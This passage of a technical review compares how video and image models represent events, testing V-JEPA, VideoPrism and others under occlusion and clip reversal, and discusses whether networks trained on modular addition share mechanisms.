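VideoPrism and V-JEPA 2.1 responded very differently to patch dropout, which blanks out small blocks of the clip, each 16 pixels square and 2 frames long. With half the blocks blanked out, VideoPrism's features still had a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact clip, but its probe's accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's features changed more, but its probe's accuracy was 46.1%.

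On a similar sample of intact clips, VideoPrism scored 20.6% and V-JEPA 2.1 scored 63.6%. VideoPrism therefore kept about 13% of its accuracy and V-JEPA 2.1 kept about 72%, so the difference is still large after accounting for their unequal starting scores.

The similarity can stay this high if all clips' vectors share a large component, which can also inflate interpretability scores. If the shared component were seven times as long as the part specific to each clip, damage could replace the specific part entirely and the similarity would still be 0.98. VideoPrism's vectors probably share a large component, because its features for pure noise had a similarity above 0.77 to those for real clips.

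Alrasheed and colleagues attribute VideoPrism's stability to contrastive training, which draws different views of the same concept together. That is possible, but they tested no other contrastive video encoder, and an architectural detail could also produce a large common part. The probe was also trained only on intact clips, so retraining it on damaged ones might recover some of the lost accuracy.

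### Models trained on labels

In an appendix, Alrasheed and colleagues compare frozen V-JEPA 2 with two models trained on Something-Something-v2 labels. One is a TimeSformer that started from an ImageNet classifier and had no self-supervised stage. The other is a base-sized VideoMAE, fine-tuned on those labels after 2,400 epochs of masked reconstruction.

TimeSformer lost accuracy fastest as the corruption grew, and its features changed the most. V-JEPA 2 was the most accurate of the three under every type and severity of occlusion, even though all the weights of the other two were trained on the same kind of clips. The fine-tuned VideoMAE was more robust than TimeSformer, though both were trained on the same labels. This suggests that a model's initial weights affect its robustness even after fine-tuning.

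They also tested the models on 1,992 clips of pretended or failed actions, such as pretending to pick something up. The hand moves much as it would in the real action, and the main clue is that it never grips the object. The fine-tuned VideoMAE was about as accurate as V-JEPA 2, and TimeSformer was much less accurate.

Among the frozen encoders, both V-JEPA models outperformed VideoMAEv2 on nearly every pretended action. The gap was widest for actions that Alrasheed and colleagues classed as depending on fine contact cues. They assigned the classes by verb, and 13 of the 14 actions with small objects were in that group, so the gap could reflect object size as much as contact. The result for the fine-tuned VideoMAE suggests that a network pretrained with masked reconstruction can learn these cues if it is fine-tuned on labels that depend on them.

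This is a rare test of a self-supervised video model against one trained only on labels, but it does not isolate the effect of labels because the models also differ in architecture and training data. TimeSformer divides its attention between space and time, and it was trained first on still images and then on at most about 220,000 clips, while V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of video. Sarkar's study also found relatively robust supervised models, which is another reason to doubt that labels always make a network brittle.

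### Playing the clip backwards

Reversing a clip keeps every frame, so only the order can reveal the change. If a clip shows a hand pushing a ball to the right, the reversed clip looks like a hand pulling it to the left. Alrasheed and colleagues measured whether a model's answer changes accordingly with the Directional Semantic Coherence Score,

$$\mathrm{DSCS} = r_{\text{sem}} \times (1 - \cos_{\text{rev}}).$$

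Here $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the share of changed predictions that switch to an opposite action, and $\cos_{\text{rev}}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of the original and reversed clips. A score is high only if reversing a clip changes its features and the changed predictions tend to be opposite actions. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism.

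The factor of 9 overstates the difference in what the models represent, because the formula includes the same cosine similarity that was misleading for VideoPrism. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the test on EGTEA Gaze+, a dataset of kitchen activities filmed from the cook's viewpoint, and reported both parts of the score, the flips and the distance between features. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.77 × 0.63 = 0.49 and VideoPrism 0.43 × 0.15 = 0.06, a ratio of nearly 8. The distance contributes a factor of 4.3 to that ratio and the flips 1.8.

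The flip rate also has a weakness, because it depends on how accurately the probe classifies the original clips. A probe that misclassifies a push as a fold is unlikely to switch to predicting "pull" when the clip is played backwards.

A related test replaced all the frames with copies of a single one. VideoPrism's features for the frozen clip had an average similarity of 0.86 to its features for the original, compared with 0.60 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.34 for V-JEPA 2. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that one frame accounts for nearly all of VideoPrism's representation. But VideoPrism's accuracy also fell to near chance. If its probe had relied only on appearance, a still frame should have preserved most of the original 20.6%, so the small part of VideoPrism's features that varies between clips seems to contain some information about change over time.

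### A shared direction for time

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, measured the effect of reversal more carefully. When a clip runs backwards, the tokens for its first moment show what used to be its last. Comparing tokens at the same position would therefore register a change even for an encoder that processes each frame separately. Kim and colleagues first put the tokens back in their original order. With $z(v)$ for the tokens of clip $v$ and $z_T(v)$ for the realigned tokens of its reversal, the change is

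$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(v) - z_T(v)\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[d] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

The consistency $\kappa$ is 1 if reversal moves every clip's tokens by the same vector, and about 0.001 if it moves each clip's tokens in a random direction.

They used 1,200 clips from Something-Something-v2, and also trained linear probes to tell each clip from its reversal, from a half-speed version or from its mirror image. Chance is 50% for all three probes:

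| Encoder | Objective | Time direction | Speed | Motion direction | $\kappa$ for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Image-text contrast | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% | No change in tokens |
| ViCLIP | Video-text contrast | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% | 0.001 |
| VideoMAE | Masked reconstruction | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% | 0.003 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 Large | Latent prediction | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% | 0.037 |

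Motion direction is easy to decode from all four encoders, including SigLIP, which processes one frame at a time. Kim and colleagues point out that the direction can be predicted from the object's starting position, because something that moves right usually starts on the left. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that two networks represent motion in the same way, or that they represent motion at all.

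Probing for the direction of time separates the encoders much better. VideoMAE scores no higher than SigLIP. SigLIP's individual tokens cannot contain the direction of time, but a probe can still get 65% by comparing tokens from different moments. Masked reconstruction seems to have added little beyond this that a linear probe could use, while latent prediction added about 15 points.

Relative to the overall variation between tokens, reversing a clip changed VideoMAE's tokens about eight times as much as V-JEPA's, but the direction of the change was nearly unrelated from clip to clip. V-JEPA's changes were partly shared across clips, but a $\kappa$ of 0.037 means that the common vector accounts for under 4% of the squared change. A large distance between the features of a clip and its reversal, as in the directional coherence score, is therefore poor evidence that a network represents the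 direction of time.

The speed results are harder to interpret. For VideoMAE, a simple rule estimated from eight pairs of clips distinguished normal speed from half speed with 100% accuracy, while the linear probe trained on all the clips used for fitting reached only 76.8%. The probe must have missed a signal. Slowing a short clip, unlike reversing it, may repeat some frames. If it does, the signal might just be two identical frames within one tubelet, which a network trained on pixels would detect easily.

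Kim and colleagues also used a harder, three-way question about relative speed. A probe scored 86.7% on V-JEPA's frozen features and 36.4% on SigLIP's, where chance is 33.3%. But a language model given V-JEPA's features answered at chance, so its training on captions and questions had not taught it to use the speed information in those features.

None of the four encoders learned from action labels, but their inputs also differed. V-JEPA 2.1 divided each time step into 576 patches, compared with 196 for VideoMAE. ViCLIP received 16 frames, while V-JEPA and VideoMAE received 32.

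### Objective, data or frame sampling?

The original V-JEPA helps to separate these explanations. It has the same architecture and objective as V-JEPA 2, but trained on about 2 million clips instead of 22 million, and takes 16 frames at 224 pixels, the same input as the fine-tuned VideoMAE. Alrasheed and colleagues included it as a control for the amount of data. Their results on EGTEA Gaze+ also allow a fairer comparison with VideoMAEv2. "Kept" is the share of an encoder's own clean accuracy that survived, averaged over all types and severities of damage:

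| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Kept under corruption | Kept under occlusion | Similarity after reversal | Changes to an opposite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 90.5% | 0.48 | 81.1% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.37 | 77.1% |
| V-JEPA | 64.3% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 0.37 | 79.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 81.0% | 75.9% | 0.57 | 60.9% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 0.85 | 42.5% |

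Under occlusion, the original V-JEPA kept hardly more of its accuracy than VideoMAEv2, and it kept less when the occluder was a moving grey block (90.5% against 92.2%). Most of V-JEPA's advantage appeared only in later versions, which had more data, longer clips and higher resolution. The original V-JEPA's figures therefore don't support Alrasheed and colleagues' claim that occlusion robustness is direct evidence that predicting features works better than predicting pixels.

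V-JEPA already had the advantage under corruption, though it was modest. Excluding elastic distortion, which greatly reduced every encoder's accuracy, V-JEPA kept 93.1% and VideoMAEv2 kept 90.2%.

Sensitivity to time direction looks much more like an effect of the objective. V-JEPA, trained on a tenth of the data, was as sensitive to reversal as V-JEPA 2. On pairs of opposite actions with the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge, a linear probe scored 67.8% on V-JEPA, 66.0% on V-JEPA 2 and 63.1% on V-JEPA 2.1. It scored 60.7% on VideoPrism and 56.8% on VideoMAEv2, although those two ranked in the opposite order on the directional coherence score.

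Alrasheed and colleagues chose these pairs after first trying pairs with the same action and different objects, such as taking a plate and taking a cup. VideoMAEv2 separated those earlier classes unusually well. The researchers reasonably replaced them because a model could tell the classes apart by the objects alone. The discarded test still suggests that VideoMAEv2's features are organised more around objects than around the direction of events.

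Alrasheed and colleagues also found differences when they used the encoders to plan movements for a simulated robot arm. For each encoder, they trained a small network of the same design to predict how an action would change the features, then searched for actions that would open a drawer or close a door. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts, V-JEPA 2 in 58, VideoMAEv2 in 21 and VideoPrism in 19. Linear probes could locate the object to within about 2 centimetres from all four encoders' features, so good planning required more than the object's position. The test did not include the original V-JEPA, so the later V-JEPA models' data or resolution could explain the gap.

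It is less clear why latent prediction would favour the direction of time. Alrasheed and colleagues argue that V-JEPA predicts future patches from earlier ones. But in the V-JEPA that Bardes and colleagues describe, the mask hides the same areas in every frame, so the network predicts hidden patches using the visible areas of both earlier and later frames. Kim and colleagues assume in their derivation that the training loss does not depend on the direction of time.

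The prediction targets may also explain why V-JEPA and VideoMAE differ on the time-direction probe. V-JEPA's targets, unlike pixels, can carry information from the whole clip. Once these features contain some information about direction, the network can predict them better by representing direction itself. Running the probe on the matched pair of networks that Bardes and colleagues trained would be a good test of this. If both scored about the same, the difference between V-JEPA and VideoMAE would have to come from something other than the prediction target.

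## What do image models show about the effect of the training objective?

There are few matched video networks like the pair that Bardes and colleagues trained, one to predict pixels and one to predict features. For still images, researchers have released hundreds of networks, including families that share an architecture and a dataset and differ mainly in objective. Studies of these networks still reach different conclusions about how much the objective matters, largely because they measure different things.

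### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Mahner and colleagues ran 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through 162 image models. By their own listing, 121 of the models are supervised, 21 are self-supervised, 19 learned from images paired with text, and one is untrained. From the activations $z$ in each model's penultimate layer, they computed how similar every two photographs are:

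$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated this matrix with a much smaller one:

$$\min_{W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S - WW^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

$W$ has one row per photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give high weights to photographs of dogs and weights near zero to all others. Rotating a network's activations leaves $S$ unchanged, so this method avoids the main problem with matching neurons. Because the weights are assigned to photographs, the dimensions of any two models can be compared directly.

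For each pair of models, an algorithm matched the 50 dimensions one to one to maximize their total squared cosine similarity. Matching each dimension to its most similar counterpart instead would have left 43% of the candidates unmatched and used others repeatedly. To correct for chance, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and calibrated each score as Gröger and colleagues did. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score across the other 161 models.

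The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on the same model from different starting values gave a median agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is generous because the network stays the same. Two networks that differ only in random seed would probably agree less, and their agreement would be a more useful ceiling for judging the effect of an objective.

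A score of 0.54 also doesn't show how well the dimension matches between any particular pair of models. It could match moderately well in all 161 models, or perfectly in 87 of them and not at all in the rest, and the word "universal" would be accurate only in the first case.

To find out what 1,059 dimensions represent, crowdworkers looked for a common theme among the 64 photographs with the highest weights for each one. They found none for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by meaning or by both meaning and appearance. More universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths, although the dimensions there had less to do with meaning.

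However, universal dimensions were no more important to a model's own geometry than other dimensions. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced $S$, the decline had almost no correlation with the removed dimension's universality (0.01 across all dimensions). A researcher who compares models only through features that people can name will therefore tend to overestimate how much the models share.

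### Varying one factor at a time

Mahner and colleagues next averaged the 50 scores to give each model a single universality score. These averages had no reliable correlation with model size or with accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, $\omega^2$ estimates the share of variation between models that the factor explains, and $g$ is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

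| Models | What varied | Effect size | Corrected $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | $\omega^2 = 0.07$ | 0.33 |
| 12 models from matched families | Smaller or larger ImageNet | $g = -0.18$ | > 0.99 |
| 23 ResNet-50s from Taskonomy | Type of task | $\omega^2 = 0.60$ | < 0.001 |
| 10 self-supervised ResNet-50s | Contrastive or other objective | $g = 1.76$ | 0.065 |
| 9 transformers from the SLIP family | Contrast between views, with text, or both | $\omega^2 = 0.38$ | 0.43 |

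They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, which is fair, but the objective may still have more than a small effect. The three comparisons of objectives or tasks have the largest effects in the table, and two of them involve ten models or fewer. The correction for multiple tests also appears to have multiplied each $p$-value by five. Without it, the values would be about 0.013 for the self-supervised ResNet-50s and 0.09 for the SLIP family. Among the ResNet-50s, contrastive models scored higher than models trained on tasks such as solving jigsaws or recognising rotated images. In the SLIP family, models trained only to match images with text scored lowest.

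Taskonomy is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data, each trained on a different visual task. The networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal ones. Removing noise is loosely related to masked reconstruction, since both require a network to restore pixels.

All the Taskonomy groups scored low, with averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to narrow training. But the object and scene classifiers also scored far below the median, so the task can't be the whole explanation. The shared training images may also be responsible. In a separate group of four models that differed only in their data, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, and those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

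Another result suggests that objectives can change universality. After further training to match human judgements of similarity, eight of nine models became more universal. Across the full set, more universal models better predicted both human judgements ($r = 0.76$) and the activity of neurons in macaque visual cortex ($r = 0.74$).

The study includes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels alongside self-supervised models, but its main text does not directly compare the two types.

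### Similar sums, different updates

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares six ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Three learned from labels. The other three used SimCLR, a contrastive method in which a network has to recognise two altered versions of the same picture among altered versions of others.

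A ResNet, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a running sum. Grigg and colleagues used CKA to compare both the sums and the separate outputs between supervised and self-supervised ResNets. The outputs were similar in the earliest layers but differed substantially after that. The sums still stayed similar until the last group of blocks, where they diverged quickly. The researchers conclude that the networks reach similar representations by different means.

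The sums can also stay similar when the later updates differ, if those updates are small compared with the existing sum. Suppose two networks have the same running sum, of length 10, and each adds an update of length 1 at right angles to that sum and to the other network's update. The updates have a cosine similarity of 0, but the new sums have a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. After ten such updates, the similarity is still 100/110, or 0.91. CKA can behave the same way because the directions with the most variance dominate it. Similar sums in the middle layers may therefore reflect what the early layers added, and don't necessarily mean that later blocks rebuilt the same structure.

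The divergence at the end of the networks is easier to explain. SimCLR's activations became steadily less sensitive to alterations of the picture, as its objective requires. In the supervised networks, sensitivity increased until the last group of blocks, where the activations rapidly aligned with the ten classes. A linear probe for the class still became more accurate with depth in both kinds of network. SimCLR also trained for longer, with 1,300 passes through the data compared with 300 for the supervised networks, and the pictures were altered to a different degree.

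### Attention in six vision transformers

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six transformers of the same size, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, mostly on 5,000 ImageNet images. One was trained with labels and another, CLIP, with captions. DINO and MoCo were trained to match views of the same image, and MAE and BEiT to reconstruct hidden patches.

All six models had what Walmer and colleagues call offset local attention heads, which attend to a neighbouring token in a fixed direction, such as the one directly above. The researchers argue that transformers need these heads because, unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in way to check how two adjacent features are arranged. In all six, attention also picked out the main object about as well by layers 3 to 6 as in later layers.

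The models differed more in their late layers, where MAE and BEiT kept both local and long-range heads while the other four had only long-range heads. In CLIP and the label-trained model, attention in the middle and late layers formed sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent relation to the image.

In the last layer, the similarity between models depended on which tokens were compared. DINO and MoCo were somewhat similar to CLIP and the label-trained model when CKA was measured on the classifier token, the extra token that usually feeds the output. When CKA was measured on the patch tokens, MAE was close to DINO and MoCo, while CLIP and the label-trained model had little in common.

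Walmer and colleagues also tested the features without further training. The table shows each model's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects from their nearest labelled neighbours, and its score for following objects in DAVIS videos, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model | Learned from | Naming objects | Following objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained | ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 0.59 (8) |
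| CLIP | Captions | 75.8% | 0.60 (9) |
| DINO | Matching views | 76.1% | 0.60 (12) |
| MoCo | Matching views | 71.6% | 0.61 (11) |
| MAE | Hidden patches | 45.2% | 0.54 (12) |
| BEiT | Hidden patches | 26.8% | 0.58 (9) |

The training objective had a large effect on naming and a small effect on following, although the label-trained model had an advantage because it had already learned the same ImageNet classes.

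The second result is relevant to the video models that Kowal and colleagues studied, which also followed visible objects about equally well whether they were trained with or without labels. Image networks process each frame separately, so they can follow an object only by its appearance and position. A video model could do the same, so its success at following objects is not evidence that it represents motion, let alone that two models represent motion in the same way.

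### When the pictures change

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, make the strongest claim that the training objective matters. They compared 64 image models (30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 trained on images with text) on 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. They computed the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, which gave 2,016 scores per dataset, and then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another.

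The similarities between models on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with those on another. So if model A resembles B more than C on one dataset, it will usually do so on another, although the similarity scores themselves can change considerably. The correlations were highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised models and models trained with text. Architecture and size affected the correlations less than the training objective did.

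This correlation measures how consistent the similarities between models are across datasets, not how high they are. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on another. The correlation is 1, though none of the pairs are very similar. If the scores are 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on the first dataset and 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 on the second, the correlation is −1, though the models in each pair are nearly alike. In the actual results, models trained with text were the most similar to one another, while self-supervised models were less similar but their similarities were more consistent across datasets.

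A varied group of models can also look more consistent simply because its scores are more spread out. If $\sigma_s$ is the spread of the stable differences between pairs and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the random changes that each dataset adds, the expected correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With $\sigma_e = 0.05$, a group with $\sigma_s = 0.15$ would reach 0.90 and a group with $\sigma_s = 0.05$ only 0.50. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that the wide variety of self-supervised tasks may contribute to their result. But they prefer the explanation that labels and captions tie a network's features to particular categories, so the features transfer poorly to pictures without those categories.

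Training data is another possible cause, since only models trained with text used the largest datasets, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet was supervised. The researchers repeated the analysis with six reference models: a ResNet-50 and a large transformer for each of the three kinds of objective. Self-supervised models still gave the most consistent similarities. Using these reference models controls for architecture and size, but not fully for data.

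### How the objective can seem to matter little or a lot

| Study | Layers | Pictures | What it measured | Effect of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahner and colleagues | Mainly penultimate | Objects | How often dimensions recur | Clear between Taskonomy tasks, uncertain elsewhere |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Near the output | 23 datasets | Whether CKA scores keep their order | Largest of the factors tested |
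| Grigg and colleagues | All | CIFAR-10 | CKA | Small on the middle sums, large on the last |
| Walmer and colleagues | All for attention, last for CKA | Mainly ImageNet | Attention, CKA, task scores | Large in late layers |

The choice of layer explains part of the disagreement. In Grigg and colleagues' networks, comparing the middle sums suggests that labels matter little, while comparing the last ones suggests that they matter a lot. But layer choice does not explain why Mahner and colleagues disagree with Ciernik and colleagues, because both groups mainly used late layers, where the objective should have the most influence.

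Average universality scores and CKA could lead to different conclusions about the same models. For example, half of a large set of models might learn from labels and half by self-supervision. Each model might have 25 dimensions that occur in every model and 25 that occur only in models with the same objective. The shared dimensions would score 1 for universality and the objective-specific ones about 0.5, so every model would average about 0.75. Comparing these averages would show no effect of the objective, although it determines half of each model's dimensions. A table of CKA scores would show two clusters, one for each objective. Ciernik and colleagues did find that models tended to cluster by objective.

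The actual set is less balanced. A dimension that occurred in all 21 self-supervised models and nowhere else could score at most 20/161, or 0.12, so it would look almost specific to one model. Mahner and colleagues' embeddings are public, so one could calculate universality separately within and between the supervised and self-supervised groups. That would answer the question more directly than either study's published scores.

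### From images to video

The factorisation would work equally well on video clips, because it requires only that all the models process the same inputs. But if the objects vary much more than their movements, the similarity matrix will mostly reflect the objects. To find dimensions for motion, a researcher would need many clips of the same few objects moving in different ways.

In video, an offset head could attend to the token one patch to the left and one time step earlier, where a ball rolling right has just been. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a fixed attention pattern can partly replace V-JEPA's local heads. A TimeSformer cannot have such a head because its attention is divided between space and time. A missing head could therefore be evidence about the effect of the training objective only if the label-trained and self-supervised models both use undivided attention.

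The objectives and labels carry over less well to video models. None of the networks studied by Mahner et al., Grigg et al. and Walmer et al. learned V-JEPA's task, and only Walmer et al. included networks trained to reconstruct masked patches. ImageNet's labels name objects, so classifiers trained on Something-Something-v2 might share dimensions for events that no image classifier needs.

Nor can still images show whether two networks agree about time. If an image network processes a clip frame by frame and averages the results, the clip's vector is

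$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z(x_t),$$

which is the same when the clip runs backwards. All image networks used in this way therefore treat a clip and its reversal as identical, whatever their objective. Yet the direction of time is where V-JEPA and VideoMAE differed most clearly. Two objectives could produce the same dimensions for dogs, food and furniture and still lead video models to represent the order of events quite differently.

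## Can two models match and still compute differently?

Nobody knows what algorithm V-JEPA or ViViT uses to follow a ball, so we can't check whether a similarity score or a matched concept correctly indicates whether they use the same one. Researchers can check this in small networks trained on arithmetic, because they have worked out much of what those networks compute. However, they still disagree about whether two thoroughly analysed networks of this kind share a mechanism.

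### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 12$, this is clock arithmetic, so 7 + 8 = 15 leaves a remainder of 3.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$ and described two procedures. Both begin by placing each number on a circle,

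$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the frequency $k$ is a whole number that emerges in training. On the clock face with $k = 1$, 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°.

The Clock procedure adds the angles to get 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, and attention can do this multiplication.

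The Pizza procedure instead takes the midpoint of the two points. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies at 225°. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies at 45°, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line, which it can do with absolute values.

The two procedures give a candidate answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

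The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 + 8 but only 0.26 for 4 + 11, although both sums leave a remainder of 3. It is zero for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 because the numbers in each pair are opposite each other, so a single circle can't distinguish these sums. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

The Pizza and Clock procedures can both solve the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza pattern in a transformer with fixed, uniform attention and the Clock pattern in an ordinary one. The correct answer's score depended more on $a-b$ in the first network than in the second. An index that runs from 0 to 1, and rises as this dependence weakens, was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. When they isolated single circles in the first network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores,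 compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Comparing the two networks' number circles would not reveal any of this. If the frequencies are the same, the circles are identical and their CKA score is 1, regardless of how the later layers use them.

### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. They trained networks of two architectures on seven tasks from this family, with four random seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm. In this algorithm, the network represents each input as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads off the answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.

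However, the choice of matrices varied with the seed. Across 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, some sets of matrices appeared often, others rarely and one never. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished *strong universality*, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from *weak universality*, in which models follow common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Their results supported the weak claim and contradicted the strong one.

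Two networks can run the same algorithm and still have representations that don't match. A second Clock network with $k = 5$ places each number 150° after the previous one, so 7 is at 330° and 8 is at 120°. Their angles again add up to 450°, and 3 is again at 90°. The algorithm is the same, but the neighbours of 7 are now 0 and 2 instead of 6 and 8. Over the twelve numbers, the linear CKA between the two circles is exactly 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

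### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, two smaller remainders are enough to identify 7 + 8 modulo 12. Dividing 15 by 3 leaves 0, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. Dividing 15 by 4 leaves 3, so the answer must be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is 3, the only number on both lists.

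Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. According to McCracken and colleagues, neurons do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which they call an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify the answer. They connect this to the findings of Stander and colleagues, who reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements and found coset circuits instead of the matrix algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues had described.

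Across seeds, sizes and architectures, the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$ fitted most first-layer neurons well. But McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that any neuron whose response is a wave meets their abstract definition, so it is easy to satisfy. The substantial findings are that the neurons respond as waves at all, and that networks with learned embeddings need few frequencies, a number that grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

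In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. They grouped the first-layer neurons in Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks by frequency and analysed each group's inputs together. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance and formed a disc, as the Pizza procedure predicts. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors, formed a torus in four dimensions, so architecture can still change the geometry.

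This result concerns the first layer after attention. It doesn't undo the measured difference in how the two networks' final scores depend on $a-b$. The verdict therefore varies with the description:

| Description | Clock and Pizza, same frequency | Two Clocks, $k=1$ and $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | Same | Same |
| Abstract algorithm (several waves single out the answer) | Same | Same |
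| How one circle combines two numbers | Different for Zhong and colleagues, same for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Same |
| Where each number sits | Same | Different |

Comparing two models at either extreme of detail is uninformative. At the coarsest level, every network that solves the task matches every other. At the finest level, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A researcher who chooses the level after seeing the results can conclude either that the models match or that they differ, so the level has to be chosen beforehand.

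The same problem arises in causal abstraction, where a researcher maps parts of a network to the variables of an algorithm and checks that interventions on both have corresponding effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that this test becomes vacuous unless the researcher restricts the map in advance. A sufficiently flexible map can produce the match itself, much as a trained stitch can turn clusters of noise into correct labels.

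### Many explanations of one network

Fixing the level does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections.

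They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run alone. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

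This makes both mismatches and matches between networks' explanations unreliable evidence. Two researchers could each find a perfect circuit in the same network and, because the circuits differ, wrongly conclude that they had studied two mechanisms. If two networks have 45,500 explanations each, there are about two billion pairs to compare, and a match somewhere among them would be weak evidence that the networks work alike.

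XOR is an extreme case because a circuit only has to get four input combinations right. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They leave open whether large transformers have the problem to the same degree.

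There is some evidence that separate sets of neurons in a language model can have the same effect on which answer it prefers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) patched 12 neurons in three small language models to shift their answers to two-step questions, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". The patch reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could reverse the preference alone. Yavuz identified these sets from the models' scores and did not check the text the models would then write.

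*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a partial remedy for cases where several components can each produce the same effect. Adding interventions on single components to the test can restore a unique explanation, at least in the case the paper analyses. A coarser description might also treat interchangeable components as one. The paper adds that, in practice, current measures still leave several possible explanations.

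### When one mechanism looks like two

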